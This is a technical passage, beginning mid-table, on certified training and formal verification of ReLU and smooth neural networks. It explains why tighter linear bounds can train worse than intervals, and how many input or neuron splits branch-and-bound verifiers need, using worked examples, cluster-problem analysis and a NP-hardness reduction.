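| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN or DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues repeated the comparison on four image sets and more than one architecture, and intervals came first in five of the six settings. They also prove that if one bound is always tighter than another, the best possible weights for the tighter bound certify at least as many images as the best possible weights for the looser one. Gradient descent must therefore be failing to find the best weights for the tighter bounds.

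One reason is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. For an undecided ReLU with input t, CROWN and DeepPoly use either 0 or t as the lower line. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the network computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is a weight. For w from −1 to 0, CROWN uses the line 0 and computes a minimum of 1, which is correct. As soon as w exceeds 0, it switches to t, and the computed minimum drops to about 0, although the true minimum is still 1. The gradient is zero just before the jump, so it doesn't show that the bound is about to drop.

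Always using 0, as the DiffAbs library does, removes this switch, but the training loss can still jump when a neuron's lower limit rises past zero and its lower line changes from 0 to t.

The other reason is what Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. They moved the first layer's weights along a straight line and examined how the bounds changed. Interval bounds change piecewise linearly. CROWN and DeepZ divide by the width of each undecided neuron's range, so their bounds become ratios of polynomials. With two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the upper limit on the degree of these polynomials is 15,000. Typical degrees are lower, but such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

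One experiment tested the effect of jumps by loosening the intervals before every ReLU. One version added a constant amount on each side. Other versions added an amount that varied between zero and that constant and jumped as the bounds moved, so their intervals were always tighter than the constant version's. When the constant was 1, training with the constant version certified 80.0% of images, compared with 81.8% for a version with few jumps and 57.0% for one with very frequent jumps. When the constant was 1.5, the corresponding results were 77.3%, 79.6% and 11.3%. Tighter intervals therefore help when jumps are rare, but frequent jumps can make training much worse.

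Jovanović and colleagues systematically tried other combinations of upper and lower lines to remove the problem from existing bounds, but fixing one weakness usually made another worse, and none of the variants beat intervals. The training scheme CROWN-IBP instead combines a CROWN loss with an interval loss, and it often outperforms intervals alone.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to them, which turns a jump into a slope. In the example above, the computed minimum is flat at w = −0.1, but its average over random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 falls there at a rate of about 2.3 per unit of w. Gradient descent can therefore respond to the drop before reaching it. In a real network, estimating this average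 takes extra bound computations at every step.

Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron bounds, which they say nobody had yet done. Their theorems show that suitable networks exist, but the experiments with CROWN and DeepZ give reason to doubt that tighter bounds alone would make those networks easy to find.

Jovanović and colleagues experimented only on small balls around images, which they did not split. ART and CT-BaB trained successfully with linear bounds on much larger regions, probably in part because they split them. Jumps and high sensitivity come only from undecided ReLUs, and smaller pieces have fewer of these, with narrower ranges. In the example with ReLU(x + w) + 1, cutting the input range into four equal pieces limits the drop in the computed minimum to 0.25. Splitting is impractical for images because they have too many inputs. One could measure how much it helps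 in low dimensions by training the same controller on the same pieces, once with intervals and once with linear bounds.

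## How many pieces are needed

Splitting the input region works for controllers with two to eight inputs but does almost nothing for an image with 784 pixels. A short calculation explains why and shows how much a wider margin or a tighter bound would help.

### The counting formula

Suppose the bound gap is at most C·wᵖ on a piece whose sides all have width w. The number C describes how loose the bounds are, and the order of convergence p describes how quickly splitting tightens them. The bounds prove the property on a piece when the gap is smaller than the margin m, so any piece narrower than (m/C)^(1/p) is small enough. If the region has width W along each of d inputs, every input needs about W·(C/m)^(1/p) slices, which gives

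**number of pieces ≈ (W·(C/m)^(1/p))ᵈ**

The refinement depth is d times the base-2 logarithm of the bracket. For W = 1 and C/m = 10:

| Inputs | Pieces, p = 1 | Depth, p = 1 | Pieces, p = 2 | Depth, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 6.6 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 16.6 | 316 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 1 million | 19.9 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 100 million | 26.6 | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| 784 | 10⁷⁸⁴ | 2,604 | 10³⁹² | 1,302 |

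Equal bisection needs more pieces, because the number of slices per input must be a power of two. With five inputs, rounding ten slices per input up to 16 raises the count from 100,000 to about a million.

By the same formula, a budget of ten million pieces allows about 3,200 slices per input for a network with two inputs, 15 with six, seven with eight and 1.02 with 784.

On images, even a small reduction in the gap requires too many pieces to be practical. If all 784 pixels contribute equally to the gap and p = 1, halving one pixel's range removes 1/1,568 of the gap. Reducing the gap by 1% therefore requires halving the ranges of 16 pixels, which creates 65,536 pieces. Reducing it by 10% requires halving the ranges of 157 pixels, which creates about 10⁴⁷ pieces.

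For low-dimensional problems, the formula often overestimates how many pieces are needed because it assumes equal cuts along every input and applies the smallest margin and the loosest bounds everywhere.

### Why some bounds tighten faster

Wang and colleagues' convergence theorem gives p = 1 for interval bounds, so halving every side of a piece halves the guaranteed limit on the gap.

Linear bounds can have p = 2 on smooth functions. Between two points on a curve that are w apart, the straight line joining them differs from the curve by at most w²/8 times the curve's largest second derivative, so halving w divides this limit by four. *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization* (Kannan and Barton, 2017) lists several bounding methods proven to have second-order convergence on smooth functions.

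The same reasoning applies to whole networks with smooth activations. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) encloses each activation in a network with polynomial activations between two parallel lines, and proves that the distance between the lines is at most a constant times the square of the neuron's input range. The distance between the network's upper and lower bounds is then the sum, over all neurons, of the distance between the neuron's lines times the size of the neuron's coefficient in the backward pass.

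A higher order doesn't help much if C is large. *The cluster problem revisited* (Wechsung, Schaber and Barton, 2013) analyses αBB, a second-order method that makes a function convex by adding a bowl-shaped parabola for each input. With d inputs and a piece of width w, the gap can be as large as αdw²/4, where α is the steepness of the parabolas, so C grows with the number of inputs. If a first-order method has constant C₁ and a second-order method has C₂, the second-order guarantee is better only on pieces narrower than C₁/C₂.

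ReLU networks fall between these cases. Linear bounds are exact on a piece where no neuron changes sign. Elsewhere, the upper line on a ReLU is too high by up to a quarter of the neuron's input range. This error shrinks in proportion to w, so p = 1.

If there are few bends, most pieces don't cross any. On a 10 × 10 grid, a straight bend crosses at most 19 of the 100 squares. But a network with hundreds of neurons has hundreds of bends, so a verifier may need a very fine grid for most pieces to avoid them all.

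### Cutting some inputs more than others

In the radar example, the gap is at most the width in v plus a quarter of the width in θ. Halving the ranges of both inputs at each step takes 256 pieces to bring this bound below 0.5. Cutting v into 20 slices and θ into two brings it to exactly 0.5 with 40 pieces.

The smaller count comes from giving each input an equal share of the remaining gap, here 0.25. When the gap is a weighted sum of the widths, this arrangement uses the fewest pieces, apart from rounding to whole slices. An input that already contributes less than its share may need no cuts.

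The number of inputs that need cutting is a kind of effective dimension, and it can be much smaller than d. Suppose the margin is 1 and a network has eight inputs, two of which contribute 5 each to the gap and six of which contribute 0.05 each, for a total of 10.3. Cutting every input into 11 slices brings the gap below the margin but produces 214 million pieces, whereas cutting only the two important inputs into 15 slices each does the same with 225.

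The effective dimension depends on the margin as well as the network. If the margin in this example fell to 0.3, the six minor inputs alone would use all of it, so at least one of them would need splitting too. Densely connected networks tend to spread the gap over many inputs.

Engineers can reduce the effective dimension by choosing a region that is narrow in most directions. Albool and Shoukry did this for some tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. They let the pitch, pitch rate and forward speed vary by 16 times a typical sensor error, and the other 14 variables by four times. The resulting property is weaker because it covers fewer states.

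### Small pieces cluster around the worst point

A verifier that splits only unproved pieces can use large pieces wherever the margin is wide. The number of pieces this saves depends on how quickly the margin grows away from the worst point.

Suppose x ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and F(x) is the amount by which the property holds at x. The minimum of F is 0.0001, at x = 0. A verifier keeps bisecting each piece where the gap is at least the minimum of F on that piece.

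| F(x) | Pieces if the gap is w | Pieces if the gap is w² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 everywhere | 16,384 | 128 |
| 0.0001 + x² | 474 | 14 |
| 0.0001 + \|x\| | 28 | 14 |

With first-order bounds and the smooth minimum in the second row, most of the 474 pieces lie close to zero. Specialists in global optimisation call this the cluster problem, a name Du and Kearfott introduced in 1994. They used branch-and-bound to find a function's minimum, but the mathematics is the same. An optimiser must prove that the function is nowhere more than a tolerance ε below the best value found, and ε corresponds to the margin.

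Wechsung and colleagues work out how the cluster grows as ε shrinks. Near a smooth minimum, the function stays within ε of its lowest value up to a distance proportional to √ε. First-order bounds need boxes with width proportional to ε, so the cluster is about 1/√ε boxes across. With d inputs, the number of boxes is proportional to (1/ε)^(d/2). Making ε 100 times smaller multiplies that number by ten with one input and by a million with six.

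Second-order bounds require boxes whose width is proportional to √ε, so the number of boxes in the cluster no longer depends on ε. It still depends on how C compares with λ, the function's second derivative in its flattest direction at the minimum. With eight inputs, the formulas in the paper give these upper limits:

| Looseness of the bounds | Boxes needed around the minimum |
|---|---|
| C ≤ λ/8 | 1 |
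| C between λ/8 and λ/4 | 17 |
| C between λ/4 and 3λ/8 | 129 |
| C = 4λ | 327,680 |

These counts assume that the minimum is at the centre of a box. If it is at a corner, as many as 2ᵈ boxes can contain it, which is 256 for eight inputs. Bisecting a region centred on the minimum produces this arrangement.

ReLU networks have an advantage here because they are piecewise linear, so F often rises in straight lines from its minimum, as in the last row of the first table. Reducing the smallest margin in that example from 0.0001 to 0.000001 raises the number of pieces only from 28 to 40. Kannan and Barton note that first-order bounds can be enough to control clustering when the minimum is at a kink. However, Lyapunov and barrier conditions also involve the system's equations, which are usually smooth.

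### When the margin is zero

The number of pieces needed tends to infinity as the margin shrinks to zero. If F is zero at some point, the true worst case on every piece containing that point is zero or less. Any gap between the computed and true worst cases then makes the computed one negative, however small the piece is, so only bounds that are exact on that piece can prove F ≥ 0. No sound bounds can prove F > 0 there, because it is false at that point.

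This always happens when two regions with opposite requirements touch, because a continuous F must be zero where they meet. Leaving a space between the regions makes a proof possible, but the pieces may still have to be small. For F to go from −m to m across a space of width s, its slope must reach at least 2m/s. A verifier that applies one Lipschitz constant everywhere then needs pieces narrower than s wherever F is flat and equal to m. Multiplying the network's outputs by a constant doesn't help, because it changes the slope and the margin by the same factor.

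The Lyapunov condition has zero margin at the equilibrium, so verifiers allow a small tolerance or leave out a small box around that point. If the margin grows with the square of the distance from the equilibrium, the cluster calculation shows that a tolerance 100 times smaller requires about a million times as many pieces in six dimensions with first-order bounds. With second-order bounds, the number barely changes.

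Shrinking the omitted box around the equilibrium is often practical. Suppose a piece is small enough whenever it is no wider than its distance from the equilibrium, measured along the coordinate where that distance is largest. Each halving of the box's width then adds a shell of 12 pieces in two dimensions, 4,032 in six and 65,280 in eight.

Small pieces can also cluster at the edge of a certified region. Kannan and Barton show that constrained optimisers use many boxes to cover points that only just violate a constraint. The Lyapunov property has a similar structure because a state passes if V falls fast enough or the state is outside the region. If engineers make the region as large as possible, states at its edge only just satisfy both conditions.

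A slightly smaller region can be much easier to verify, as the reactor from the Lyapunov example shows. With V = x² and κ = 0.1, V falls fast enough up to x = 2.216, where the margin is zero, so the largest possible threshold ρ is 4.91. With ρ 10% lower, at least one of the two conditions holds near the edge with a margin of about 0.14.

### What training can change

The number of pieces needed depends on C and m only through their ratio. Training can change both, which a verifier of a fixed network cannot do. Adding a constant to the required class's score, as PatchPro's patches can, raises m without changing C. Smaller or better-arranged weights can reduce C.

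Reducing C/m helps more when there are more inputs. With p = 1, halving C/m divides the number of pieces by 4 in two dimensions, by 64 in six and by 256 in eight. For images, which have many inputs, splitting cannot close even a modest difference between the gap and the margin, so training has to make the gap on the whole region smaller than the margin. Certified training for image classifiers does this on small balls, where W is also small.

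The need for accuracy limits how much training can widen the margin. If the correct value of F at some input is 0.1, a network can have a margin above 0.1 only by being wrong at that input. This may help explain why Lin and colleagues' networks were more accurate with splitting, since a narrower margin is enough when the pieces are smaller.

Physics can also limit the margin by which a condition holds. When the reactor is 2.1 degrees above normal, even the strongest cooling only brings it down to 1.94. With V = x², the Lyapunov condition then holds by at most about 0.21, whatever the controller's weights. Training could change the shape of V, but it cannot make the cooling stronger. Any further progress in verifying the condition has to come from tighter bounds or smaller pieces.

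### The worst case

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced Reluplex, that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete when posed as a search for an input that violates a property. Checking a proposed violation is quick, but no known algorithm finds one quickly on every network.

A standard logic puzzle shows why. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list of n clauses such as "A or B or not C". A network can represent this with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where "not C" is 1 − C. If a clause's three terms have values a, b and c, the network scores it as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 when any term equals 1. The network adds up these scores and subtracts min(x, 1 − x) for every input x, which penalises values other than 0 and 1. ReLUs can compute this penalty as x − ReLU(2x − 1).

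The output reaches n exactly when some choice satisfies every clause, so proving that it always stays below n − 0.5 means proving that the puzzle has no solution. If each clause uses three different variables and there is no solution, the output never exceeds n − 1, so the property holds with a margin of at least 0.5. The difficulty comes from the number of possible choices, which is 2ᵈ for d variables, rather than from a tiny margin.

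Like the hardness result for interval bounds, this one concerns the worst case, so a particular controller with six inputs may still be easy to verify.

### Alternatives for many inputs

Splitting on neurons becomes more attractive as the number of inputs grows. Albool and Shoukry's method chooses the input or neuron split that it estimates would reduce the gap most. Halving a neuron's range removes about three quarters of that neuron's contribution to the gap. Halving an input's range narrows every neuron's range, but only according to that input's share of it.

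Suppose a network has 100 neurons that contribute equally to the gap, and every input contributes equally to each neuron's range. Splitting a neuron then removes 0.75% of the gap. Splitting an input removes an estimated 44% with two inputs, 16% with six and 0.13% with 784. In this example, neuron splits become better at about 133 inputs. If a few neurons cause most of the gap, they become better with far fewer inputs.

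A neuron split is harder to exploit than an input split because the inputs that satisfy it usually don't form a box. Akinwande and colleagues explain that fixing a neuron's sign may not by itself tighten the linear bounds. The verifier β-CROWN therefore builds the condition into the function it bounds. For example, let F = x₁ − x₂ on the unit square, and suppose a split requires x₁ ≥ x₂. The box alone gives a lower bound of −1. Wherever the condition holds, F is at least F − β(x₁ − x₂) for any β ≥ 0, and choosing β = 1 gives the exact lower bound, 0.

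Verifiers can also use linear conditions to shrink a box without creating more pieces. Clip-and-Verify, a recent addition to α,β-CROWN described by Li and colleagues, does this during the search. For example, if a linear bound on the unit square shows that violations are possible only where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, the verifier can discard everything outside the smaller square where both inputs are between 0 and 0.5. This works less well when a condition involves many inputs, because the condition may cut off corners of the box without narrowing any side.

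Albool and Shoukry also split several neurons at once. The ends of a neuron's range require extreme combinations of inputs that rarely occur, so most inputs produce values near the middle. For a first-layer neuron with 784 equally weighted inputs, the values within four standard deviations of the mean cover only 8% of the range. The method puts this central part in one piece and the two tails in others. Splitting ten neurons this way creates at most 21 pieces, compared with 59,049 for every combination of the three parts across the ten neurons.

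In tests on image classifiers, the method searched a box around a test image for all the inputs that lead to a chosen set of outputs. The outputs were chosen so that about half of the box would lead to them. The method certified, on average, between 2% and 85% of those inputs, depending on the network design. A comparison method that split only inputs certified none of them in any of 108 runs, although it typically made about ten times as many splits.

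The comparison supports neuron splitting for images, but Albool and Shoukry built the input-splitting method themselves, and their networks don't use ReLUs. The test's score also increases with the volume certified, and each tail contains only about 0.003% of a piece's volume, so leaving it unproved hardly affects the score. A proof that a property holds everywhere has to cover the tails too, and in the example above, each tail still spans 46% of the neuron's range.

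Another approach is to describe the input with fewer numbers. *BAB-ND* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) plans robot movements using the positions of a few keypoints on each object instead of camera images. Its branch-and-bound search splits the space of possible action sequences, whose dimension is the number of action variables per step times the number of steps. The search discards sequences whose estimated objective value is worse than that of the best plan so far, but it aims to find a good plan, not to prove a property. A verifier could also use keypoints, though its proof would not cover the vision system that finds them.

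Albool and Shoukry tried a related idea on TinyBERT, a small language model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. They let one word vary, which reduces the input to 312 numbers, and trained a simpler network to imitate the last part of the model. They proved that 6,320 of 6,321 substitute words would not change the simpler network's classification. TinyBERT itself kept its classification for all 6,321, but the proof doesn't apply to it.

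For controllers, Akinwande and colleagues split on the system's state at later time steps as well as on neurons. One cut at a later step can directly tighten the bounds on that step's equations, whereas a verifier that splits only the starting states may need many cuts for the same effect. Even so, they say leading solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.
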